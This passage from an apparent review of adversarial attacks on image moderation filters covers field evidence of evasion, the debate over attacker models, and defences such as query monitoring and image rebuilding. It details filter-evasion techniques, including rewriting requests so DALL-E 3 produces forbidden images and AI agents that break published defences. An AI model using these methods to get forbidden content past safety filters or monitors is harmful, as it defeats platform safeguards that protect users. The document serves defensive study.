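Peng and colleagues then trained the model to read such text without first blurring or shrinking the picture. During training, a frozen copy of the model was given the original picture, a shrunken version and the correct text. The model being trained received only the original, and learned to give each next character roughly the same probability as the copy did. Its score rose from 26.5 to 88.6, but it lost about three points on a standard test of questions about documents. Unlike the training on SmuggleBench, this clearly improved the reading itself. An operator could therefore close much of this gap, but only for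 a model it can retrain. Peng and colleagues did not test an evader who adapts to the new model.

### Unusual settings and unaltered pictures

A filter can also miss forbidden content because of what surrounds it. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, give the example of a nude person who would be blocked in an empty scene but may pass when standing among dressed people. They tested classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini on 36,000 generated pictures of forbidden content in varied settings. Depending on the classifier, 4.1 to 36 percent of the nude and sexual content passed as safe.

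They then used the failures to train a language model that rewrites requests to image generators, which made the pictures up to six times as likely to evade detection. With the image generator DALL-E 3, rewritten requests raised the chance of getting a forbidden picture from zero to over 50 percent. This method changes only the text of the request, so the evader doesn't need an existing picture to edit.

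Filters miss many pictures that nobody designed to fool them. Qu, Shen and colleagues built UnsafeBench from about 10,000 photographs and AI-generated images, each labelled as safe or as unsafe in one of 11 categories. They scored eight classifiers by F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed images and false alarms. The best overall, GPT-4V, scored 0.847 on sexual content but 0.423 on hate. It missed 14.4 percent of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5 percent of the safe ones in that category. Q16, a smaller classifier, made fewer false alarms on hate but missed 30.6 percent of the hateful images. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed well-known symbols, such as a swastika in a tattoo.

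Qu, Shen and colleagues took 17 photographs that three older classifiers had flagged correctly and turned them into oil paintings of varying strength and grids of smaller pictures. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painting effect got stronger or the grid got finer. Someone might make such a picture purely as art or to evade a filter.

In the same study, computed noise was again far more effective than random noise. Random noise of up to 1 percent of the brightness range changed almost none of the five older classifiers' correct answers on photographs, while noise of the same size computed by projected gradient descent changed at least 99.8 percent of them. The speckles in the audit by Alecci and colleagues had to be so visible because their positions were not chosen by a search.

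*RedEdit* describes a program that searches for ordinary photo edits that get unsafe images past detectors. A vision-language model suggests edits, and a planner tries the most promising sequences and backtracks when one fails. With fewer than two edits on average, 76.2 percent of unsafe UnsafeBench images evaded the detectors, and 93.0 percent of the harmful meaning survived. Alecci and colleagues fixed their edits in advance, so their results probably understate what a patient person with a photo editor could do.

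### Adversarial example or ordinary weakness

If someone inverts a photograph to get it past a filter that flagged the original, and people still recognise it, the inverted photograph is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. It is less clearly one if the filter would have missed the original too. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how filters handle plain and altered images, which SmuggleBench does not do. They took 62 plain images of slurs and hate symbols, used an image generator to work them into harmless-looking scenes, and kept 1,571 results in which people could find the message. The table shows the percentage that each filter flagged.

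| Filter | Slurs, plain | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, plain | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| Safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |

Hiding the message clearly fooled Q16, which flagged most of the plain symbols but only a quarter of the hidden ones. OpenAI's filter does not check images for hate, and it flagged only one of the 23 plain slurs and one of the 39 plain symbols. It passed 99 percent of the hidden messages, but this figure is therefore not an attack success rate.

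The broader definition by Gilmer and colleagues doesn't require an adversarial example to be an altered version of an original input, so it includes the rewritten requests of Xie and colleagues. But it still depends on intention, which a filter can't detect. It excludes a swastika tattoo that a filter misses in an ordinary photograph. When OpenAI's filter passes a pornographic picture because it is in black and white, the error is the same whether the person who posted it was trying to evade the filter or just likes black-and-white photography.

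An operator can choose a fix by testing whether the filter catches the plain version of an image, which takes one extra query per image. If the filter catches it, training on altered pictures or checking each upload at several sizes may help. Otherwise, the operator needs a filter that covers that category of content. OpenAI's filter passes slurs even in plain type, so training it to read the same slurs when hidden would achieve little on its own.

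## Reports from live platforms and the people who defend them

Audits show which edits could get a picture past a filter. To learn which edits people use, researchers have to examine pictures that users posted and ask the people who run the filters what they see.

### Altered advertisements on Chinese social media

In 2018, Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, for their paper *Stealthy Porn* (2019). Both platforms ban pornography, and the researchers looked for pornographic images that advertised apps, gambling sites or something similar and had been distorted to get past a filter.

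Ordinary filters could not find these pictures, since the spammers had made them to evade detection. The search therefore relied on two things that an advertiser cannot hide: a way to make contact, and enough visible nudity to attract customers. The researchers' program first discarded every picture without text or a QR code. In the rest, one neural network located and outlined each person, and a second classified that region alone as pornographic or not. This removes much of the clutter that causes errors when a filter processes the whole picture. Finally, the program ran the remaining pictures through filters from Google, Baidu, Clarifai and Yahoo, and kept those that at least one filter had failed to flag.

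On a test set of 250 altered advertisements and 250 other images, the program flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly. It missed 38 advertisements, mostly because it failed to detect the text. In the full collection it flagged 4,353 images, about one in 930. Yuan and colleagues describe over 4,000 of these as confirmed, even though false alarms can easily outnumber real finds in such a rare category. The table shows how the spammers had distorted the confirmed images.

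| Distortion | Images | Share of all finds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9 |
| Stickers or other objects covering part of the body | 1,517 | 34.8 |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9 |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0 |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7 |
| Overlaid texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0 |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 46 | 1.0 |

Many pictures combined several distortions, and 816 had at least three. All of these changes are easy to see.

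All four filters missed 35.6 percent of the collected pictures, but this is not an attack success rate, because the collection leaves out every picture that all four caught and nobody knows how the filters would have classified the originals. Yuan and colleagues therefore distorted 250 ordinary pornographic pictures themselves, which made the filters from Google and Yahoo much less likely to flag them. Turning a picture upside down had little effect, but tilting it diagonally had a large one, perhaps because the filters' training pictures included few tilted ones.

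They also searched the pictures they had found for any that looked almost untouched and still passed every filter, as an adversarial example with faint noise would, but found none. To check that their program could detect such pictures, they made 200 of them with a white-box attack on Yahoo's filter, whose weights are public. Yahoo's filter passed all 200, and their program flagged 196. This is good evidence that spammers on these two sites were not relying on faint computed noise in 2018. The evidence about visible noise is weaker, because nobody can tell by eye whether speckles came from an optimisation or a photo editor.

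The spammers relied on volume instead. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures and 1,314 accounts, and 1,238 of the pictures were variants of a single image with different distortions. Some variants probably also had different fingerprints, so banning one fingerprint would not have removed them all. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that, under Meta's rules, computing noise for one picture would use up about 12 accounts. At that rate, this campaign had enough accounts for about 110 pictures, so a shortage of accounts does not explain why the spammers kept to simple edits.

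The crawl also shows that a filter's usefulness depends on how a site applies it. Baidu runs the forum Tieba and sells one of the four filters. Its filter flagged 1,546 of the finds, of which at most 958 came from Weibo, so at least 588 were on Tieba when the crawler arrived. Baidu may have removed some of them soon afterwards. By the end of August 2018 it had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, whereas 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

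These results may not apply to other countries. A smaller search of Twitter found only six such pictures among 80,000. Yuan and colleagues think China's strict ban on pornography gives spammers there more reason to distort their pictures.

### How users respond to a filter

People with no interest in machine learning have found similar tricks. According to The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn*, users could once get nude pictures past Facebook's filter by overlaying dots or a grid on the skin. When Facebook noticed, users switched to other shapes and patterns. The company then set up an "AI Red Team", a group of employees who try to find patterns of failure in its models before outsiders do.

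Gilmer and colleagues describe this kind of contest as a repeated game. A defender responding to attacks already in use can collect examples and train on them, but this advantage lasts only until users change the pattern. It is much harder to build a defence against patterns nobody has tried yet.

The same contest has arisen over text in pictures. Facebook published details of a tool that reads the words in memes, and within about a week some users began brainstorming how to thwart it, according to Columbia Engineering's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI*. QAnon is an American conspiracy movement.

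A 2019 Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Business Standard, described a fake social media profile of a well-known person. The profile photograph had tiny white dots scattered over the face. Engineers at ZeroFOX, the security company that found the profile, thought someone had placed the dots to fool a filter that looks for celebrity impersonators, but they were not certain. An unnamed technology executive also spoke of groups launching "probing attacks" on social media filters. A Facebook spokesman said the company knew of users trying to trick its image recognition, often to sell drugs or guns, and that most of their methods were rudimentary.

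Simple methods can still do great harm. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users uploaded millions of copies of the video he had streamed. Some edited it slightly to evade fingerprint matching, and others filmed it playing on a screen, so the copies no longer matched the original. Facebook's classifier for terrorist videos should have caught the copies that matching missed, but it had learned from footage filmed by bystanders or accomplices, and the gunman had filmed from his own viewpoint. The classifier had trouble with the unedited video too, so its failure was an ordinary weakness rather than a result of the evasion.

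Users rarely document what they try, so it is hard to know how much someone can learn from a live filter by trial and error. In 2018, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata tested this for the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, in *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments*. WeChat, a Chinese app with over a billion users, removes politically sensitive pictures without telling the person who posted them. The researchers posted pictures from an account registered to a foreign phone number and checked whether an account with a Chinese number could see them, so each test gave them only a yes or a no.

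Researchers worked out that WeChat had two filters, one that reads text and one that compares pictures with a list of banned ones. They suspected that the first filter converted pictures to greyscale before reading them, so they wrote banned words in a colour as bright as the grey behind it. A person can read the words, but they vanish when software removes the colour. All 150 test pictures got through. Large characters made of many small letters also got through every time.

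For the second filter, Knockel and colleagues mirrored 15 banned pictures, and WeChat let all of them through. When they reduced the same pictures to pure black and white, which destroys much more detail, WeChat still removed 13. A classifier that recognised what a picture showed would probably have caught the mirrored versions too, so they concluded that this filter only matched pictures against a list. They got past both filters with only a good guess about how the software worked, without using gradients or confidence scores.

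### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Users still alter pictures to get past filters. The images with hidden text that Peng and colleagues tested in October 2026 came from a working moderation system.

OECD's *Instagram AI Fails to Block Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that sexually explicit videos on Instagram drew millions of views, including from minors, and exposed users to malicious links. The entry attributes the filter's failure to malfunction or circumvention, and only circumvention would count as an attack.

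Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (September 2026) reported that the Tech Transparency Project had counted 332 advertisements containing child sexual abuse material that Meta failed to detect that year, most of them for AI apps. Matching uploads against known images cannot catch newly generated ones, altered or not, so the number of forbidden images a site misses is a poor measure of how often people attack its filter.

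### What stands between an attacker and Facebook's classifier

Before Facebook's classifiers analyze a picture, other layers check for scripts, fake or stolen accounts, and spam-like activity. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, explain that the layers share information. If an account looks suspicious, but not enough to block, Facebook can reduce how many posts it may make. Facebook can also remove a post, ban the user, demand proof that the user is human, or wait before acting.

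If the earlier layers work well, most of the forbidden content that reaches the classifiers comes from real people acting on a small scale. The Tieba campaign would have had difficulty getting that far because it reposted similar pictures from over a thousand accounts. Those layers have no pattern to detect when someone posts a single nude photograph with dots on it, by hand and from a long-standing account, or when a harasser posts one altered picture of a victim. Against such users, the classifier and the matching system are almost the whole defence, and most of these users would only know how to make simple edits.

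This account of the layers dates from 2022, and a description of a design cannot show how often it succeeds.

### A search for adversarial examples among phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in practice. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports. The word "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

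They then turned to a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another well-known site to steal passwords. Its detector uses several image classifiers to examine a screenshot of each page for features such as logos and login forms. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated 40 frequently copied sites, and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers independently searched these screenshots for possible adversarial examples, and stopped after 4,600, when they had found 100. The other 4,500 had confused the detector only because they were unfamiliar, for instance because a company had a new logo.

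The attackers mostly made simple changes to the parts of a page that identify the company. They restyled its name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. They left out the name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Some attackers misspelled words such as "password". Phishers have used tricks like these against text-reading software for decades.

The review offers limited evidence about stronger attacks because the analysts received only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An adversarial example that worked well would have made the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it. The review is therefore better evidence of what partly successful evasion looks like than of how rare computed attacks are.

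Even for the 100 pages, Apruzzese and colleagues could not be sure how the attackers had made them. A blurred logo might come from a gradient calculation or from a guess, and they point out that only the attacker could say for certain. They consider guesswork much more likely because it takes less effort. The same uncertainty applies to the dotted profile photograph and the noisy advertisements on Tieba.

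A 2021 contest gives an idea of how much work more careful attacks take. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors, and four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries but finished on the 42nd and last day. A single person finished on the 12th day with 608 queries. The fourth team apparently automated its work and made 9,982 queries. Counting queries, flagged or not, leaves out this labour, which may be a criminal's largest expense.

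### Why defenders give these attacks low priority

Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys suggesting that most companies have not prepared for adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020. Most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. In 2021, many of the developers whom Boenisch and colleagues questioned admitted that they had never thought about securing their models. Bieringer and colleagues concluded from interviews in 2022 that most developers lacked the understanding to secure their models, although a third felt insecure about such attacks. When Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures that year, the general reaction was "Why do so?"

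These surveys cover machine learning in general, and few of the respondents are likely to have run a content filter or a cheque reader. They also measure how worried people are, which can differ from how much danger they face, because a developer who has never considered an attack would not notice one. The answers date from before vision-language guard models came into wide use, so opinions may have changed.

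Predictions of a wave of attacks have not been reliable either. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The handful of results in the incident database in August 2022 does not support that forecast, though victims do not report every attack.

In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist for AI at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not his team's first concern. Battista Biggio, a longtime researcher of such attacks, replied that testing for them can still reveal blind spots in a complex system. Konstantin Berlin, who leads AI at Sophos, answered that its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. He also argued that computing an adversarial example is easier than building a tool whose results vary enough that a defender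 cannot block them all with one rule. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

They were discussing malicious software, but the argument also applies to spam. If every altered picture has the same kind of noise, a site can train a detector for it. The argument applies less well to a harasser who needs to post one picture once, because the site may never see a second example. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly observe that the company in this exchange was thinking of large-scale attacks, while researchers often have a more selective attacker in mind. Berlin's point about engineering costs may also be getting weaker, since Krylov and colleagues have used language models to improve programs that attack perceptual hashes.

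### The dispute over realistic attackers

Field reports from 2018 to 2022 contain many examples of visible noise, blur and stickers, but no confirmed use of faint computed noise. This fits the argument by Gilmer and colleagues that an attacker who can choose or visibly change the whole picture has no reason to limit the change to a few levels of brightness. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the worse picture. Similarly, knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to make a self-driving car miss it than computing stickers for it.

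In a test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes the filter makes a mistake. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of forbidden pictures. A spammer who posts 20 unaltered pictures gets about one through. If a defence against small perturbations raises the miss rate to 10 percent, the spammer gets about two through, so the defence helps the most likely attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried visible changes on the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within the limit on pixel changes it was trained to resist. They drew a straight line at a random angle across a digit, which left it readable. With no knowledge of the network, they needed a median of six tries to make it misread a digit. When they changed only the background, well away from the pen strokes, they could make it misread every digit.

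Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend the stricter tests. They accept that a limit on pixel changes does not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against the larger ones that real attackers can make. They also follow the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a secret, such as a password or fresh random numbers, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs. A filter's design meets neither condition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise argues that a defender should assume at least that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can query it.

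There are also practical reasons to test against a strong attacker. If a model fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports that stronger attacks dramatically lowered the measured accuracy of defences that had seemed to work against weaker ones.

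The two sides agree that resisting small perturbations does not make a system safe, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. They disagree about how much failing the test matters. Carlini and colleagues are right that being allowed to make larger changes only helps an attacker. But the attacker in a strict test usually also has the model's gradient, which a spammer facing a private filter does not. An operator therefore cannot tell from a failed white-box test how many spammers will succeed.

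They also disagree about cost. *Obfuscated Gradients* counts two defences as equally robust even if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute against one and one second against the other. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the whole purpose of security is to make attacks more expensive. Nine extra seconds hardly matter to anyone, but 12 suspended accounts or six weeks of expert work might. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27 percent did not mention costs at all, and only 20 percent experimented on real systems. In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged other researchers to study real systems too, and named content filtering first.

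How often attackers turn up also matters. Let *p* be the share of inputs that come from attackers, *g* the accuracy that a defence gains on those inputs and *l* the accuracy it loses on all others. The defence raises overall accuracy only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*.

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a robust model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1 percent of the inputs. In the crawl of Tieba and Weibo, altered advertisements made up about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a defence that stopped all of them would still lower overall accuracy if it reduced accuracy on other pictures by more than about 0.11 percentage points. An operator may still want such a defence, because missing an abusive picture can do far more harm than wrongly removing a harmless one. *g* and *l* should then measure harm instead of accuracy, and whether the defence is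 worthwhile depends on how the operator values each kind of mistake.

Goodfellow added a different view to the 2018 paper, arguing that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. By this standard, the danger has grown as open guard models have spread. When a service uses one unchanged, the assumption that the attacker knows everything about the model is accurate.

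### Digit readers

All the attacks in these reports target image filters or phishing detectors. Researchers can collect pictures from a public forum but not the cheques that customers deposit, so a study like the one by Yuan and colleagues could not have found an attack on a bank.

The closest examples to attacks on digit readers were the contact details on the advertisements. Spammers wrote account names and numbers in hollow, semi-transparent or handwritten characters, apparently so that text-reading software would miss them. They also distorted QR codes. A common open-source scanner failed to read 595 of 1,430 codes that still worked in WeChat's own scanner. These are real attacks on software that reads characters and codes, but the spammer only wants the software to read nothing, while a dishonest depositor needs it to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

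Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would use adversarial examples against handwritten digit readers, since ordinary forgery is simpler and more likely to pass human inspection. They make the same point about number plates altered to fool traffic cameras. A person would inspect a misread plate, and a driver who wants to avoid a fine can cover the plate with mud.

If a thorough search of court records and bank reports found no adversarial cheques, that would be fairly good evidence against large-scale fraud of this kind, because large losses attract investigators and the writers of the cheques would notice the wrong sums on their statements. It would be weak evidence against occasional use, because a bank that corrects a misread cheque may never ask whether someone caused the error. If a bank investigated one misread cheque in 20, and one investigation in 50 became public, a thousand successful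 attacks would produce about one public case, and the public report might wrongly list the cause as a smudge.

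## Tests of defences

Published results are a poor guide to which defences are worth using unless the test included an attacker who knew about the defence. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a decade of slow progress even against small perturbations, and attribute this partly to tests that were not rigorous.

### Adversarial training when the attacker's model differs

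Researchers usually test adversarial training against an attacker who has the same network as the defender. A spammer is more likely to prepare pictures on a surrogate network with a different design and different training images. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) measured how much adversarial training helps in that case. They trained 240 networks for each of three simple tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. The networks differed in the source of their images, their design, the balance between the two classes and the training method. The researchers ran about 130,000 tests with seven computed attacks and six simple edits, such as blur and inverted colours.

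Their main measure compares the attack success rate against an ordinary network, *A*₀, with the rate against an adversarially trained one, *A*₁:

mitigation = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀.

The mitigation is 80 percent if training cuts the success rate from 50 to 10 percent, and −50 percent if the rate rises from 4 to 6 percent.

The best method created new adversarial examples throughout training and gradually made them stronger. It often cut the success of the strongest attacks by more than 60 percent, and by up to 96.69 percent on the bikes. Accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed, whereas Bunzel found clear losses in *VanillaBench*. The tasks were easy and only a fifth of the training images were adversarial, which may explain the difference.

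In 20.53 percent of the tests, however, training made the network easier to fool. Most of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20 percent of the time before training, so a rise of a point or two counted as a large loss. Judging by the number of tests in each condition, training backfired about 8 to 12 percent of the time when the attacker's network had the same design as the target, and 24 to 27 percent when it had a different one. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) had found that attacks across different designs almost always fail, so backfiring in those cases does limited harm.

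Marchiori and colleagues computed all their perturbations on ordinary networks. The best results above may not hold against an attacker who expects adversarial training and uses an adversarially trained surrogate, because *Defense That Attacks* found that perturbations computed on such surrogates transfer better. Training on simple edits gave smaller but steadier gains and may suit a filter whose opponents mostly use photo-editing software.

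### Resizing and compressing images first

Most systems resize or compress a picture before classifying it, which can destroy a fine perturbation. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested how much this protects a photograph classifier from attackers who see only its final label.

In one test, the system shrank pictures from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping about one pixel in 21. This raised the total change (L2) that a standard attack needed from 3.6 to 16.5. The attacker didn't know about the shrinking and altered every pixel, although about 95 percent never reached the classifier. When the system blended neighbouring pixels instead of discarding them, the total change needed rose to 25.5, about seven times the original.

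These figures overstate the protection, because the total change also grows with the size of the picture. A total of 16.5 over the large picture and 3.6 over the small one both work out at about 2.4 brightness levels per colour value, so a viewer would see equally faint noise in both. Blending raised the change only to about 3.7 levels per colour value.

An attacker who knows how the system shrinks pictures can concentrate on the pixels that matter. This reduced the total change needed from 16.5 to 3.7, and from 25.5 to 6.0 with blending. Against JPEG compression, an attacker who didn't know about the compression needed a total change of 9.2, while one who did needed only 1.5, less than with no compression.

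Outsiders can also discover the processing by guessing and checking. If a guess is right, two pictures that the guessed processing makes identical must get the same answer. On models hosted on the website Hugging Face, Sitawarin and colleagues identified common types of resizing with about 49 queries on average, and arbitrary ones with 632. An attacker needs to do this only once for each service.

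Heavier processing still gave some protection against attackers who knew about it. When a neural network compressed the pictures, an informed attacker needed a total change of 15.8, compared with 25.1 for an unaware one. In a targeted attack on a system that shrank, cropped and compressed each picture, an informed attacker needed noise of about 22 levels, compared with 13 without any processing.

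An attacker can also exploit shrinking by making a large picture that turns into a different one when shrunk. Users then see forbidden content while the filter receives a harmless image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) found that most defences against this trick fail when the attack targets the shrinking and the classifier together.

### Watching for repeated queries

An attacker who learns from a filter's answers has to submit many versions of the same picture. A site can store a fingerprint of each recent upload, look for clusters of near-identical ones and suspend the accounts behind them. Unlike a rule based on violations, this also covers uploads that the filter passed. The stealthy attack of Debenedetti and colleagues had only 79 of its 311 queries flagged, but such a monitor could link all 311. It could also detect someone working out how the site resizes pictures, because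 that method relies on pairs of pictures that differ in a single pixel.

Later attacks on such monitors vary each query more, so that its fingerprint no longer resembles that of the previous query. If the site rejects a query for being too similar, the attacker learns that more variation is needed. The variation makes each answer less informative, so the attack usually needs more queries, but it can still work. A monitor that uses a perceptual hash also has the same weakness that Jain and colleagues found in lists of banned images.

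The site also has to decide which uploads to compare. An attacker can spread the queries over a dozen accounts if the site compares uploads only within each account, but comparing them across all accounts will also match thousands of people innocently posting the same meme.

Software can now do some of this adapting. *AttackPilot* (2025) presents an AI agent that attacks machine learning services without human help and adjusts its strategy to query limits, even ones it has not been told about. The agent mainly tries to infer private information about models and their training data, and the paper includes only a brief test of adversarial examples.

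Monitoring has no effect on a picture prepared entirely on a surrogate model. A supplier that processes cheques on its own servers could easily notice a customer submitting 10,000 versions of one cheque, but not if the customer ran a private copy of the software.

### Rebuilding the picture

UGUARD, a system for social networks, tries to remove the perturbation instead of resisting it. Before building it, Bethany, Seong and colleagues tested five existing detectors on 50 sexually explicit pictures (*Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, 2023). They computed the perturbations on a public network for ordinary photographs, and four of the researchers confirmed that every altered picture still looked explicit. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each detector caught.

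| Attack | Clarifai | Yahoo | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 84 | 90 | 96 | 90 | 88.0 |
| Square Attack | 22 | 6 | 50 | 68 | 76 | 44.4 |
| Square Attack with blur | 4 | 4 | 74 | 94 | 76 | 50.4 |
| AutoAttack | 22 | 56 | 84 | 90 | 88 | 68.0 |

According to the paper's introduction, over 60 percent of the altered pictures fully evaded detection. In the detailed results, however, the most effective attack got 55.6 percent past the detectors on average, including pictures they would have missed anyway. The rate ranged from 24 percent for Google to 94 percent for Yahoo.

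The thresholds favoured the attacker too. Bethany and colleagues counted a picture as caught by Amazon or Yahoo only if its score was above 0.9. A perturbation that lowered a score from 0.95 to 0.85 therefore counted as an evasion, although a site using Amazon's default cut-off of 50 percent would still have flagged the picture.

UGUARD treats every upload as possibly altered. It separates the picture into broad shading, *x*low, and fine detail, which is where Bethany and colleagues expect to find most of the perturbation. It then replaces the fine detail with a mixture of patterns *d*₁ to *d*ₘ learned from clean pictures:

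*x*rebuilt = *x*low + *r*₁*d*₁ + … + *r*ₘ*d*ₘ.

The numbers *r*₁ to *r*ₘ set how much of each pattern to use. Patterns from clean pictures reproduce computed noise badly, so rebuilding the picture removes much of it. An adversarially trained classifier then checks the rebuilt picture. If it finds forbidden content, UGUARD blacks out the responsible region and checks again.

AutoAttack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy on sexual images from 93.3 percent to zero. UGUARD had not been trained on that attack, but its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 84.1 percent. Results for bullying and self-harm were similar. Bethany and colleagues claim protection only against known attacks and leave attacks on the rebuilding step to future work. Someone who knew the design could try to hide a perturbation in the broad shading, which UGUARD keeps.

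Blacking out a region also makes mistakes less serious, because a user who posts a harmless picture loses part of it instead of the whole post. In tests on altered pictures, UGUARD covered 18 percent of the image on average and made 96.94 percent of the pictures safer. It also hid the harmful content in 91.47 percent of 1,020 pictures from websites. The paper describes these as adversarial, but the researchers chose them by subject and included only pictures that UGUARD had already detected, so the result measures how well it covers content and is weak evidence of its resistance to attack. The method does not suit hateful memes, whose meaning often depends on the picture and its text together.

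### AI agents that break defences

Getting around a new defence used to take an expert's time. The winning team in the 2021 phishing contest needed six weeks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences for image classifiers, and added 24 that Carlini and Alex Kurakin had rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to produce adversarial examples within a set budget. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the model's accuracy to less than half.

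The agent first had to get the defended model running, then make it possible to calculate a gradient, then try a one-step attack and finally a multi-step one. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 published defences running, obtained a gradient for 22, completed a one-step attack on 13 and broke 11. Much of the difficulty was in the code. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, but those failures are not evidence of how robust the defences were.

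Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published newer scores at the ICML conference in 2025, which appear in the last two rows of the table.

| Agent | Exercises broken (%) | Published defences broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

Much more capable models have appeared since the original tests, so current agents can probably break more defences. In those tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At these prices an attacker can afford many failures, and it becomes risky for defenders to count on attacks requiring expert labour.

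A spammer cannot give an agent the code of a private filter, so the benchmark is most relevant to sites that use an open guard with a published defence. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that find better algorithms for attacking language models, but these algorithms also need the model's gradient. Developers can use the same agents to attack a defence before relying on it.

### What a stricter filter costs

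An operator can also make the filter stricter, but it will then flag more harmless posts. If a site receives 1,000,000 images a day and 1 percent are forbidden, 990,000 are harmless. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 1.5 percent would increase the number of harmless images flagged each day from 4,950 to 14,850.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 forbidden images are adversarial examples, and that the stricter filter catches 700 of these instead of 200. It raises about 20 more false alarms for each additional adversarial example it catches. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each image, checking the 9,900 extra false alarms takes 82.5 hours a day, the work of about ten people. Without review, thousands of users lose harmless posts every day. An operator might accept this to stop 500 intimate images shared without consent, but probably not to stop 500 copies of an advertisement.

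*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in defences against harmful requests encoded in images. One change reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.0 to 2.4 percent but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 57 to 76 percent. SmuggleBench showed the same trade-off, with false alarms rising to 8.2 percent after the extra training.

A digit reader can reject a doubtful document and pass it to a person. LeCun's system rejected 17 percent of business cheques. If a bank that processes 100,000 cheques a day raised the confidence threshold until the same system rejected 20 percent, employees would have to read 3,000 more cheques a day. Depositors might wait a little longer, but they would still get their money. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep altering a cheque until the reader's confidence in the wrong sum exceeds it, but the extra changes are easier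 to notice.

A website can send doubtful images to reviewers too, but it must decide whether to show them in the meantime. The reviewer also has to interpret a policy, whereas a bank employee usually only has to read a number. The cheque reader fits Raff, Benaroch and Farris's argument that most real applications may not need robust models immediately, because other design choices can remove the risk without reducing accuracy.

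### When layers add protection

Alecci and colleagues recommend using a commercial filter as one layer among several. The benefit of a second filter depends on how often it misses the pictures that the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

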